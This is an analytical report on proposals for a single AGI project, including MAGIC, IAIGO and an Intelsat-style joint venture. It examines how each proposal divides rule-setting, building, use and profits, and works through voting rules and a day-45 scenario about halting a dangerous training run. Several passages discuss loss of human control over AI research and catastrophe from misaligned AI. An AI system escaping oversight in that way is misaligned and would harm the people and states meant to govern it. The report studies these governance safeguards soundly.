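# Oversight and monopoly in proposals for a single AGI project

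## Which powers can a single AGI project hold?

In proposals for a single AGI project, one organisation would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a country, an alliance or the whole world, replacing the several companies that now compete to build it. AGI is an AI system that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, though definitions vary. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, noted that some people use the term for superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, and others for autonomous systems that outperform people at most paid work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, is concerned with AGI capable enough to change the economy, the labour market and national security profoundly.

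Advocates of a single AGI project mostly argue for it on safety grounds, but many of their plans give it powers beyond building the system. The project, or the states behind it, may also write the safety rules, decide who can use the finished system and keep the profits.

### Training runs, weights and thresholds

Developers make an AI model by training it, which means using computers to adjust the numbers inside the model repeatedly until its outputs improve. A training run is one stretch of this computing. The largest runs can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, and developers can keep improving the model afterwards without repeating the whole run.

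Training a model produces numbers called weights. Anyone who copies them has the model, so a company that wants to keep its model to itself has to protect the files that contain them. Some companies publish their weights instead. CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*, a news report on the French developer Mistral, explains that users can download these "open-weight" models and run them on their own hardware.

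Most plans for limiting AI rely on a compute threshold, which caps the number of calculations a training run may use, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The International AI Safety Report 2026 estimated that the largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Compute appeals to regulators because inspectors can find and count the chips it depends on, and because cloud providers already record how much their customers use.

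Training compute is only a rough measure of what a model can do. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that even a ceiling below current practice would not halt progress, since better data and algorithms produce more capable models with the same compute. Hausenloy and colleagues accept the problem and would lower the ceiling over time. In 2023 they suggested 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of what the largest runs probably used two years later. Someone has to keep revising such a limit, and that job carries a good deal of power.

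### Three families of proposal

Some plans have states create one body by treaty or form a joint venture. The Multinational AGI Consortium is the best-known treaty design. The usual model for a joint venture is Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that built a global satellite network and gave member countries votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use.

Other plans put the work under one government, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme in which the United States built the atomic bomb. In October 2026, the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for public ownership of the AI companies in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, which likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction. Adam Thierer takes the opposing view in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that every major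 technological revolution brings demands for central management or state ownership in the name of safety.

The remaining family of proposals is the shared research facility, modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory that runs the Large Hadron Collider. In a recent example from mathematics, after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (Koukoulopoulos, 2026) urged scientists to come together quickly and build an institutional response. Plans of this kind are often as large as the others but do not claim an exclusive right to build AGI.

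### Four powers

Asking the same four questions about every proposal helps show who would be in charge of what, because a proposal's family is little guide to that.

| Power | What it covers | Test question |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-setting | What may be trained, by whom and under what safety conditions | Who sets the limit? |
| Building | Training and improving the most capable models | Who trains? |
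| Use | Who may run a finished model, and for what purposes | Who approves use? |
| Benefit-holding | Ownership of the models, and the division of income and other gains | Who owns the result? |

For years, writers have discussed setting rules for AI separately from building it. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) weighs the case for and against centralising the world's AI rules, a question one can answer without deciding who should build AGI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also concerns rule-setting, since it proposes that states hold off superintelligence until developers can make it safely.

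Two parties can share control over how AGI is used. In Bostrom's plan, a company chooses its products and customers, but the government of the country where it is based can block products it considers unsafe. Investors can also benefit from AGI without controlling it. Bostrom sketches a company with three classes of shares, which all carry a right to profits but have 1, 10 or 1,000 votes per share. An investor who held only one-vote shares could grow rich from AGI while having almost no say in it.

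### Three grades of combination

Any two of these powers can be joined to different degrees. Under full combination, one legal body holds both. For example, *Taking control* (2023) proposes that the Multinational AGI Consortium do the research, see that the benefits reach the whole world and prevent anyone else from developing advanced AI illegally. Under common control, two bodies hold one power each but answer to the same controlling members, meaning the states, officials or shareholders whose votes or orders direct them. Under separation, the two bodies answer to different controlling members.

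An AI inspectorate with its own building, staff and founding statute can look separate from the laboratory it inspects even when the same members control both. Those members settle any dispute between the two, and they can overrule the inspector, replace her or rewrite her mandate. The inspectorate can therefore check the laboratory only as long as they want it to, although the check matters most when they don't want it.

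Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on the slightly different question of whether to have one project or several, supports this. It argues that because the US government has limited attention and only one president, fewer projects would mean closer ties between each project and the government, making them less independent of each other. It also argues that checks written into a single project would be easy to reverse because they would rest on policy, whereas competing companies must offer good terms to survive, whoever is in office.

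A separate inspectorate is still better than none, even if the same authority controls both it and the project. It leaves a written record, and officials who overrule it may have to do so in public. Fixed terms of office and a role for the courts would make interference even harder. One way to judge how much separation a plan offers is to ask who can dismiss the heads of both bodies.

The separation between company and government can also weaken over time. Bostrom sees it as an advantage of his model that the two would hold a kind of dual veto, each with significant power over the project. But he expects AI to advance faster than regulators can write rules, so he allows for regular meetings with a government task force, officials placed inside the company or, at the extreme, a public-private partnership. Each of these steps gives the government a better view of the work but also brings the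 two sides closer to common control.

### One builder does not mean one power-holder

Exclusivity is a rule that only one body, the sole builder, may build AI systems above a set limit. The rule does not determine who holds the other three powers, although proposals and their critics often conflate exclusivity with them.

Bostrom describes how a single project's powers could be separated. In the single-company version of his plan, the United States would make it illegal to run an AGI project without a licence and would license one corporation. The government would write the safety rules, and investors around the world would own the shares, perhaps with a cap of 20% for any one country. He takes no side on whether one such company is better than several. Forethought sketches a narrower arrangement, in which a central project would do only safety testing and pre-training, the first and largest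 stage of training. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access.

A government could also run its own AI laboratory while regulating the private laboratories that compete with it. It would then both build AI and set the rules for it, without having a monopoly. This position invites abuse, and Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed controls could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours. That company might then become the only builder, even though no law gave it a monopoly.

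Size alone also doesn't give a project a monopoly. Bostrom notes that a project on the Manhattan, CERN or Intelsat model would not by itself stop anyone else from building AGI, and that a global monopoly would require additional bans. The Soviet Union and other socialist countries set up a rival to Intelsat, called Intersputnik. Some plans have no central body. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 proposal for an international deal to slow AI, would have each country regulate its own companies and let every country verify what the others were doing.

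### A dangerous discovery on day 45

To see what the division of powers changes in practice, suppose that a group of countries has outlawed large training runs everywhere except at one laboratory. On day 45 of a 90-day run, engineers test a saved copy of the model and find that it can break into the control systems of power stations, which no earlier model could do.

Suppose first that the laboratory belongs to an Authority with all four powers. The engineers tell their manager, who tells the director, and no outsider has a right to know. The director can stop the run within the hour, without anyone's permission and with no lawful rival to worry about. This is a real advantage, and Hausenloy and colleagues rest much of their case on it. They argue that audits of finished systems come too late, and that overseers must be able to abort training when dangerous abilities appear.

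The director also has reasons to carry on, and everyone else with a say would lose something by stopping. The Authority set the limit, so it can decide that the new ability falls within it. A stop would waste 45 days of computing and delay income that the Authority expects to keep. Some of its member states may want a tool that disables power stations, and the Authority would decide whether to approve its use.

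Existing companies already face part of this pressure. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. The article argues that such commitments create a strong incentive against any pause once public shareholders expect quarterly results. Unlike Anthropic, a sole builder would have no competitors, but it would still have data centres to pay for.

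The powers could instead be divided among four bodies that answer to different people: an inspectorate, the laboratory, a fund that owns the model, and a licensing board. The inspectorate sets the rules and keeps its own staff inside the laboratory, an arrangement that Chan and colleagues suggest governments consider for some AI companies. Its inspectors see the test result the same evening and can order a halt. The halt delays the laboratory and reduces the fund's income, and both may complain, but neither can restart the run. The inspectorate loses nothing because its budget does not depend on the model. The licensing board forbids anyone to run the saved copy of the weights from day 45. This order matters because a halt does not erase those weights, and a model running them can already attack a power station.

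Dividing these powers also creates problems. More people know about the ability, and any of them could leak it. Inspectors who lose nothing from a halt may order too many. The laboratory may appeal, and training will continue during the appeal unless the law requires the run to stop first. Engineers who expect a halt whenever they find something also have a reason to look less hard, so the inspectors would need to run tests themselves.

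In a variant of this case, the inspectorate and the laboratory answer to the same five ministers, who have promised results by the end of the year. The inspectorate orders a halt on day 45, the laboratory appeals, and the ministers lift the order on day 47. With everybody having followed the procedure, the run continues to day 90.

### Racing against unchecked power

One argument for a single AGI project is that competition leaves developers less time for caution. A developer that is ahead of its rivals can use its lead time for safety work. As Bostrom explains the argument, a front-runner may need to pause at some critical level of ability while its researchers test safeguards, and it has less room to do so when others are close behind. A laboratory with a rival two weeks behind, for example, would lose first place if it paused for a month. Having more developers also means there are more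 places where an accident can start.

The case against a single AGI project rests on the loss of rivals. Forethought argues that without them, no outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose malpractice, and the project would face no commercial pressure to sell good systems to everyone else. A small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and, at the extreme, use it to seize permanent control.

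Chan and colleagues expect that if AI systems come to do most AI research, people could lose oversight of the work, and whoever had the best systems could overwhelm the checks that states, companies and branches of government place on one another. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), *Plan A* also lists loss of control and concentrated AI power among the problems that a slower pace would ease.

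Each side of the dilemma is weaker than it first appears. Forethought points out that regulation could restrain a race among several developers and competition sometimes rewards safety, as when companies scrutinise each other's systems. A single Western project might still race China, perhaps harder than before. On the other side, power could become highly concentrated even with several projects, in which case merging them would add less to the danger.

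Forethought finds it very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, but its best guess is that it would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. That guess depends largely on two judgements. First, Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) below 10%. Someone who puts it at 50% might accept far more concentrated power in exchange for a slower race. Second, Forethought had seen no plan for checks and balances that looked close to robust enough to constrain a central project once it had become very powerful. It allows that someone may yet design one, and it thinks the difference between a good and a bad single project is much larger than the difference between one project and several.

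## What do treaty proposals for a global AGI body combine?

Most treaty designs published since 2023 give one organisation nearly all of the four powers, and they describe what it would do in far more detail than who would control it. Forethought had seen no convincing checks and balances for a single project. A treaty body is an obvious place to look for some, because many states would have to agree on its founding document and no government could rewrite it alone.

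### How MAGIC would work

The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) is the clearest case of a sole builder. Hausenloy and colleagues give it four characteristics. It would be exclusive, as the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It would also be focused on safety, among the most secure facilities on Earth, and collective, with member states supporting it and sharing what it produced.

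The exclusivity comes from a moratorium on everyone else. States that signed the treaty would forbid training runs above a set size and require cloud providers to block them. Almost all AI companies work with these providers, and Hausenloy and colleagues think countries could use the providers' existing records instead of building new domestic monitoring systems. Because companies can also buy chips and run them privately, members would eventually keep a directory of advanced chips, and they would deny chips, blueprints and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out of the treaty or broke it.

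The limit could consist of two thresholds. A developer whose run reached the lower one, the Frontier Threshold, would have to accept closer monitoring, strict reporting and regular audits by the government of the country where the run took place. Runs above the higher one, the Horizon Threshold, would be prohibited by default. The paper doesn't give a number for either threshold, only a single limit of 10^24 FLOP for the moratorium.

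The largest training runs now probably exceed that limit more than a hundredfold, so a treaty that adopted it today would outlaw runs that companies already carry out. Because the moratorium is on training, the treaty would also have to settle what happens to the models those runs have already produced. MAGIC would begin by experimenting with the largest models of the day, such as GPT-4, the paper's example, which was released in March 2023. If MAGIC started today, it would have to either work with far more capable and more dangerous models or lag behind products anyone can buy.

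The limit would also have to keep falling as training methods improved. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 successor to MAGIC, estimates that better methods roughly triple what a given amount of training compute can achieve each year. At that rate, three years after the treaty took effect, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. To hold capability steady, the members would have to cut the limit to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a compute limit may stop working once advanced models become small and cheap to build.

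MAGIC would do its own work at a single site, cut off from the internet, in a politically neutral country such as Singapore. Its scientists would work in separate compartments and undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". They would sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison, and non-compete clauses would keep them out of similar projects after they left. These measures would protect the model from theft, but they would also make it hard for a scientist who saw something going wrong to tell anyone outside.

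### From close oversight to monopoly

The case for giving all this work to one body runs in four steps:

1. An AI system can gain new abilities rapidly while it is still in training.
2. An audit of the finished system therefore comes too late.
3. Overseers must watch training constantly and be able to abort it when dangerous abilities appear.
4. One central facility must therefore do all advanced development, and everyone else must stop.

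Hausenloy and colleagues support constant oversight by noting that models often show unexpected abilities, some of which become evident only after millions of people have used them. The argument is plausible but weaker than it may seem, because overseers who watched a training run at an isolated site would miss the abilities that become evident only through wide use.

The step from constant oversight to monopoly needs defending, because inspectors could sit inside several laboratories at once, each with the authority to stop a run. The paper accepts a version of this for runs between its two thresholds, where national authorities would oversee other people's training. It also cites compute researcher Lennart Heim's estimate that fewer than a hundred actors, and probably about thirty, could assemble enough computing to train a leading model. If there are about thirty, an inspectorate could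 plausibly station staff with all of them.

Hausenloy and colleagues compare AI with biological weapons, which governments can regulate without anyone having to engineer them first. The comparison supports acting early, but the ban on biological weapons authorises no one to build them, so the comparison supports a plain prohibition at least as well as a monopoly.

Defending the step therefore requires a further premise, and the paper contains two possible ones. The first is that safer designs cost more and do less, so competition favours unsafe ones. The second is that powerful models may leak or be stolen, which a single guarded site might prevent. Both may well be right, but the need for close oversight doesn't establish either.

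If an audit after training comes too late for a company's model, it also comes too late for MAGIC's, so somebody must be able to stop MAGIC's own training runs.

### Who would control MAGIC?

It is unclear who would oversee MAGIC. Hausenloy and colleagues mention "a monitoring agency" that would ensure the use of the best safety techniques, and they allow that an auditing body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could complement MAGIC. They don't say who would appoint either body or whether it could halt a training run, and they don't describe a governing board or a voting rule. Some gaps are to be expected in a short paper that presents MAGIC as one possible scenario, but these leave open whether MAGIC would answer to all its members, to a few founders or mainly to its own director.

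The paper divides rule-setting between the signatory states and MAGIC. The states would write the moratorium into national law and verify each other's compliance, while MAGIC would lower the compute threshold over time. As the sole builder, MAGIC would thus revise the limit that governments enforced on its would-be competitors. It would also set its own pace, expanding its models slowly if they proved safe and stopping if they did not, and the paper names nobody else to judge whether they were safe.

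States that verify each other can miss even large violations. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran a weapons programme of about 40,000 people. Western intelligence learned the programme's true scale only from defectors. A training run can be much easier to hide than a programme of that size if the developer spreads it across several data centres.

Control over how the technology is used would change as it advanced. MAGIC would start with narrow systems for scientific problems such as disease, and it would share the results with all members once they were verified as safe. Sharing such results costs almost nothing. Later, the members themselves might deploy general-purpose systems that could automate much of the economy, and the profits would then need dividing. The paper contains a promise of an equitable mechanism for this but no design for one.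 It also limits the benefits to signatories, whereas *Taking control* promised them to the whole world.

Many of those signatories would know little about what happened inside MAGIC. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that broad membership conflicts with security, so they propose inviting many states into the moratorium but few into the most advanced research. MAGIC would vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries. A small member state's scientists might therefore never enter the laboratory, though the state would have given up its right to build advanced AI and would have to help enforce the ban while it waited for its share.

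The paper also concedes that a single laboratory may be slower at safety research than several groups with different ideas. It allows for a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, although this would be somewhat less secure. The network would restore some of the variety a monopoly removes, and scientists in one laboratory might spot another's mistakes. The laboratories would still answer to the same controlling members. The paper does not address how those members would agree to any of this, beyond suggesting that the United States and a few other countries might first adopt their own moratoria and build the treaty on them.

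### Two fuller designs

Two proposals from 2024 have the institutional detail that MAGIC lacks. *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024), a report for the non-profit Future of Life Institute, proposes a new body under the United Nations. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broad treaty followed by protocols on particular problems, starting with public safety. The safety protocol could create five institutions, including a joint laboratory.

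| Task | Christoph's IAIGO | Cass-Beggs and colleagues' convention |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | General Assembly ratifies major policies | Council sets the tiers of risk |
| Assessing risk | Scientific Advisory Board, which also approves research proposals | Commission |
| Enforcement | Executive Council | Agency monitors and recommends; council decides |
| Building | Coordinated international programme, with companies taking part | Joint laboratory alone, above the limit for licensed developers |
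| Approving use | Certification before deployment | Licences for lower risks; the laboratory alone runs higher-risk systems |
| Sharing gains | Companies may sell certified AGI; IAIGO funds programmes in poorer countries | Possible later protocols |
| Disputes | Tribunal with the final word | Adjudicator, which sends findings to the council |

It is unclear whether IAIGO would be the only builder of AGI. It would ban "unauthorized" AGI development and coordinate an international research programme that incorporated leading projects, but companies that met its standards could sell the AGI they developed. Christoph defines AGI somewhat loosely, as a system that performs intellectual tasks at or above human level across multiple domains. He also gives numerical criteria, including a threshold of 1,000 petaflop-days for training runs. This is about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a twelfth of MAGIC's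 limit and less than a thousandth of the compute used in the largest runs of 2025. The threshold would cover a great deal of ordinary commercial work.

Christoph's scheme matters for MAGIC's argument because, on paper at least, it would closely oversee training without giving one developer a monopoly. Developers would submit a safety plan before they started, including a procedure for halting. Automated systems would then track their computing, their training data and the model's behaviour. Inspectors would visit high-risk sites every quarter, and 30% of all inspections would be unannounced. It is unclear whether the scheme would work, and Christoph offers little evidence that it could meet targets such as detecting 100% of unauthorised projects.

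The General Assembly would elect the Executive Council, so control of IAIGO depends largely on the Assembly's voting rules. Countries with advanced AI would get 100 base votes each, a middle group 50 and the rest 25, while companies and civil society would share 200. Suppose 190 countries joined, with five in the top group and 25 in the middle. On base votes alone, the five leaders would hold about 8% of the total and the 160 countries at the bottom about 67%, just enough for the two-thirds majority that critical decisions require. The balance of power would depend on how many extra votes the leaders received for their "technological contributions", but Christoph gives no formula for these.

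He also caps any member or coalition at 40% of the voting power to prevent domination. Taken literally, the cap makes decisions impossible, because any group large enough to pass one would be a coalition above the cap. If the cap applies only to standing blocs, a bloc with 40% of the vote could still veto every critical decision.

In an emergency, the chair of the Executive Council and two deputies could together order the shutdown of a dangerous system or restrict access to computing worldwide, without going through the Assembly. The full council would review the order within 48 hours. This speed would be valuable if engineers found a dangerous ability, but it would also let three people switch off much of the world's AI for up to two days.

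IAIGO would give the companies it regulated a role in running it. Their leaders would sit on the Executive Council, and researchers from firms such as OpenAI would sit on the board that approves research. Leading technology companies would also match the major AI powers' contributions to its technology fund. Christoph foresees that companies might capture the regulator, and he proposes strict conflict-of-interest rules, rotating oversight staff and an independent watchdog. These remedies would have to counteract the influence that the organisation's own structure gives the companies.

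Enforcement against a country would rely on support from the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and three other permanent members each have a veto. Christoph acknowledges that this veto often leads to deadlock. The United States and China, which he calls the dominant AI developers, could each block action against themselves.

### One council at the top

Cass-Beggs and colleagues sort AI systems into four tiers by risk. Systems with negligible risk would need no common rules. Those with manageable risk would need a licence under shared global standards. Only the joint laboratory could develop or run systems with higher but still tolerable risk. Systems with unacceptable risk would be banned for everyone, including the laboratory, until better safeguards existed.

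The laboratory's monopoly would grow or shrink with the danger. If AI advanced slowly and safety research went well, few models, if any, would need to go to the laboratory. If AI advanced quickly and nobody could reliably control it, the laboratory would take over many of the most advanced systems and would itself refrain from training the largest ones. The proposal would restrict these systems to one laboratory to avoid a race in which companies or countries cut corners, which is a different defence of monopoly from MAGIC's argument about oversight.

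The five bodies have separate roles, but the council makes all the important decisions. The commission assesses risk, the agency sets standards, the laboratory builds AI and the adjudicator hears disputes. The council decides how much risk is tolerable, what the laboratory should work on and when to punish a violation. Even the adjudicator can only send it findings and recommendations.

The authors suggest learning from other industries. Nuclear plants, for example, are usually required to keep the chance of severe core damage below one in 10,000 a year. A numerical limit would make the council's choices easier to criticise, but a council that wanted a particular model could still raise the limit without changing the scientists' estimate of the risk.

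The agency might be able to resist, because the laboratory could train systems above the licensing limit only if the council authorised it on the agency's recommendation. If the council could not act without that recommendation, the agency could veto the laboratory's largest training runs. The veto's strength would depend on who could dismiss the agency's head, which the paper does not specify. It calls for a "legitimate and globally representative process" but gives no rules for the council's membership or voting.

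The convention's safety protocol does not cover who holds the benefits of AI. Separate protocols could deal with access to AI, the sharing of income and the concentration of power. This keeps the laboratory's safety decisions from depending on its profits, at least at first. But the laboratory could be running before states have agreed on how to keep its controllers from becoming too powerful, although, according to the proposal, governments can negotiate several protocols at once.

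Another design, *Submittal to Future of Life Institute's "Call for proposed designs"*, combines the powers more closely. A constituent assembly would found one intergovernmental organisation to build and share the most capable safe AGI and to ban unsafe AGI. The organisation would take on only the powers that states could not reliably exercise themselves. But no developer is well placed to judge the safety of its competitors' systems, and the organisation would have to do this while its own systems competed with theirs for the lead.

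### Prohibition before building

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti and other staff of the campaign group ControlAI, puts the powers in sequence. Countries would first set up institutions and laws to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then keep the ban from collapsing under rivalry between states. After that, the plan would turn to building transformative AI that people could control. The rule-setting bodies would therefore exist before there was a large international builder with an interest in the rules.

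The plan's summary separates the tasks by phase, which helps, but it doesn't specify whether the same states would direct both the rule-setters and the later research effort. If they did, the two would be under common control from the day building began, however long the ban had lasted.

*A Narrow Path* would let authorities call on a compute provider or an AI developer to shut down a model in an emergency. One reader on the forum LessWrong objected that whoever held the shutdown switch might be slow to use it, because a shutdown would be costly for them. The reader suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue over needless shutdowns, but added that the plan might already intend this through hardware controls.

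The same discussion included a proposal that GUARD, the plan's research body, sell shares and subscriptions like a company, to win over the industry and raise productivity. That might well work, but it would also give GUARD's investors a reason to oppose the next shutdown.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Among later plans, the 2025 proposal for a treaty against premature superintelligence keeps the prohibition but has no central builder. Belfield's blueprint from the same year divides the work between an international agency, which would evaluate models and accredit national regulators, and a separate project led by the United States and its allies, which would build the largest models. Whether the agency and the project would be independent of each other would depend on how much say the United States had in the agency.

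The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy proposes an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, which would combine more powers than MAGIC would. It would gather most of the world's advanced computing into a few secure sites and develop the most capable AI there. It would also restrict research above a compute threshold to those sites, approve and monitor how states used its models, and share the resulting technology among members. A quota system could give more computing to countries with larger populations or greater needs.

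The proposal models the body's executive on the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, which could act quickly without waiting for governments. The comparison makes the plan look slightly better than it is, because the High Authority regulated coal and steel companies without producing coal or steel itself, whereas the proposed body would also develop AGI.

Unlike earlier designs, the strategy gives members a way to stop the builder against its will. A large enough minority of states could vote for a pause, and a minority of perhaps 30% could switch off computing remotely. In the extreme case, countries with the means could bomb the data centres, which the organisation would place far from cities for that reason. National authorities would also oversee the organisation's work continuously, to give states some chance of learning about a danger in time.

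A minority switch would be a real check even in the case where the same five ministers control both the inspectorate and the laboratory. In that case, the ministers lifted the halt on day 47 and the run continued. If any 30% of them could stop the run, two of the five could keep it stopped, and the three who wanted results by the end of the year could not overrule them.

Two ministers could also threaten to stop a harmless run to get something else they wanted. Perhaps for this reason, the strategy says the threshold for the remote switch might be higher, possibly above 50%. At that level, a minority could still vote for a pause but could no longer switch off the computing if the organisation ignored the vote.

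## What would a joint venture of states combine?

In a joint venture, states invest in a common enterprise and their votes follow their shares, so the largest investor can come to direct an organisation they all own. The philosopher William MacAskill has written a detailed plan for an AGI joint venture. It would hold all four powers, and the United States would own 52% of it. He modelled it on Intelsat, but his draft treaty lacks the voting rule that most restrained the United States there.

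### How Intelsat divided control

In the early 1960s the United States had the technology to build a satellite network alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives several reasons why the US government chose to work with partners instead. The government wanted a quick success in the space race, which it was losing to the Soviet Union. It also feared that AT&T, which dominated American telephony, would otherwise build a private monopoly serving only rich countries. And a global network needed ground stations abroad, which other governments had to build or at least allow.

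In 1962 Congress provided for the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company owned half by telecommunications carriers and half by the general public. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors. COMSAT (1978) describes its mandate as setting up a global commercial system with organisations from other countries. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat under an interim treaty (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966).

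Members owned the satellites in proportion to what they paid towards an estimated cost of $200 million, and each had the same percentage of the votes. The percentages came from estimates of telephone traffic. Long domestic calls counted too, which helped the United States because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. It received 61.0%, the United Kingdom 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Countries that joined later could take no more than 17% between them, and everyone else's share would shrink in proportion, so the United States could not fall below 61.0 × 0.83, or 50.6%. (Forethought gives the starting share as 60.1%, but with that figure the United States could have lost its majority.)

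Ordinary questions needed only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Fourteen matters, including the type of satellite, the budget and the largest contracts, needed the support of members whose combined votes exceeded the largest member's by at least 12.5 points. The United States could not meet that test alone, whatever its share, and because Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 points, it also needed European support. If a deadlock over the type of satellite, or over certain budgets, contracts and launches, lasted sixty days, the margin fell to the 8.5 points those three countries held, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. According to Forethought, members made most decisions unanimously anyway.

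COMSAT managed the Intelsat system, including its construction, and also cast the American votes, which gave it a majority on the committee of members that supervised its work, a clear case of common control. COMSAT drew up the budget, recommended the type of satellite and chose most of the contractors, though the committee had to approve contracts above $500,000. The committee also decided which ground stations could connect to the satellites, so Intelsat's members controlled use and benefits as well as building.

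They had less control over rule-setting. Forethought reports that the interim agreements ruled out regional systems, but the treaty text commits members only to the aim of a single global system and contains no procedure for licensing or stopping a rival.

### How the United States lost its majority

The interim treaty required its members to start negotiating a permanent treaty by early 1969. According to *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, an American briefing paper, the United States wanted COMSAT to remain manager, at least for the time being, and an annual assembly of members to be "generally of low key importance".

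The United States got much less. The permanent treaty, United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), took effect in February 1973. It made Intelsat's principal organ the Assembly, where every country had one vote. The Assembly could mostly just make recommendations, but it voted on treaty amendments and had to confirm the new director general. COMSAT's management contract would end after six years.

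On the board of governors, which ran the system, no governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the others shared any excess equally. A governor with 40% could still block decisions made the usual way, which required at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes. But the board could also approve a decision if all but three governors voted for it, whatever their shares. The United States now needed three allies to be sure of blocking a decision.

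The United States accepted less influence later in exchange for early control because all sides expected its technological advantage to shrink. Forethought warns that it may refuse a similar trade over AGI if it expects its dominance to grow.

Intelsat achieved what its founders wanted. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, its third satellite completed the global system in 1969, in time for 500 million people to watch the moon landing. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, though it had little power to forbid competitors. Europe at first lacked the technology to build a rival system, and from 1973 members that wanted a separate one only had to consult Intelsat and hear its recommendations. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of its business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

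### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adds the power to stop rivals. He uses a demanding definition of AGI, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts can.

The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. Companies and other countries could buy equity and become members, but only countries would vote. In Bostrom's investor-owned model, votes come with shares.

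Members could train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP outside the project only with the organisation's approval and with oversight to verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. This limit is a thousand times MAGIC's and somewhat above the largest training runs of 2025, and the organisation could change it as methods improved. Countries outside the organisation would be "in good standing" if they respected the same limit and did not attack members. Countries in good standing would receive a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

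The organisation would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop its models. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than otherwise, to put the project well ahead of anyone else. MacAskill expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade even without this extra spending, so a tenfold increase would mean $10 trillion. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner in exchange for developers being able to pause and resume development when it matters most, because he expects far more safety work to get done once AI systems can do much of it.

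One organisation would thus approve its rivals' training and commission its own. It would also own the models and decide when to release them. The draft treaty attached to the plan requires two-thirds of the votes for decisions it lists as major. A simple majority would settle everything else, including the examples in the right-hand column below.

| Power | Two-thirds of the votes | Simple majority |
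|---|---|---|
| Rule-setting | Deciding which countries are in good standing; enforcing the organisation's agreements | Approving outside runs above 10^27 FLOP; changing that limit |
| Building | Choosing the company that develops AGI; limiting the values and goals it may give the models | Starting, enlarging or pausing a training run |
| Use | Deploying a model; releasing its weights | Running a model inside the project before deployment |
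| Benefit-holding | Passing intellectual property to a company | Spending the project's income |

The remaining major decisions are excluding a would-be member and amending the treaty. The more natural reading leaves approval of an outside training run to a simple majority, though one could argue that it falls under enforcement. The simple-majority rule would matter a great deal to a company that wanted to train its own model, because the organisation judging its application would be paying one of its competitors.

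Training runs outside the project would have to undergo oversight, while the project's own runs would follow a responsible scaling policy, a set of safety conditions for building more capable models. The members would adopt this policy by a two-thirds vote. The plan does not provide for an independent inspector to judge whether the project had met the conditions.

### Counting the votes

The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would together hold 15%. The plan reserves 10% for countries in good standing and offers the remaining 23% for sale in stages. With 52%, the United States could decide everything in the right-hand column by itself.

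Whether the United States could also make major decisions alone depends on who buys the 23% and how the organisation counts votes. Companies' shares carry no votes, so if companies buy all of the 23% and the organisation counts only voting shares, the total falls to 77. The United States then holds 52/77, or 67.5%, which is just above two-thirds.

| Assumption | Voting equity | US share of votes |
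|---|---|---|
| Countries buy the whole 23% | 100 | 52.0% |
| Companies buy the whole 23% | 77 | 67.5% |
| Companies buy the whole 23%, and the reserved 10% carries no votes | 67 | 77.6% |

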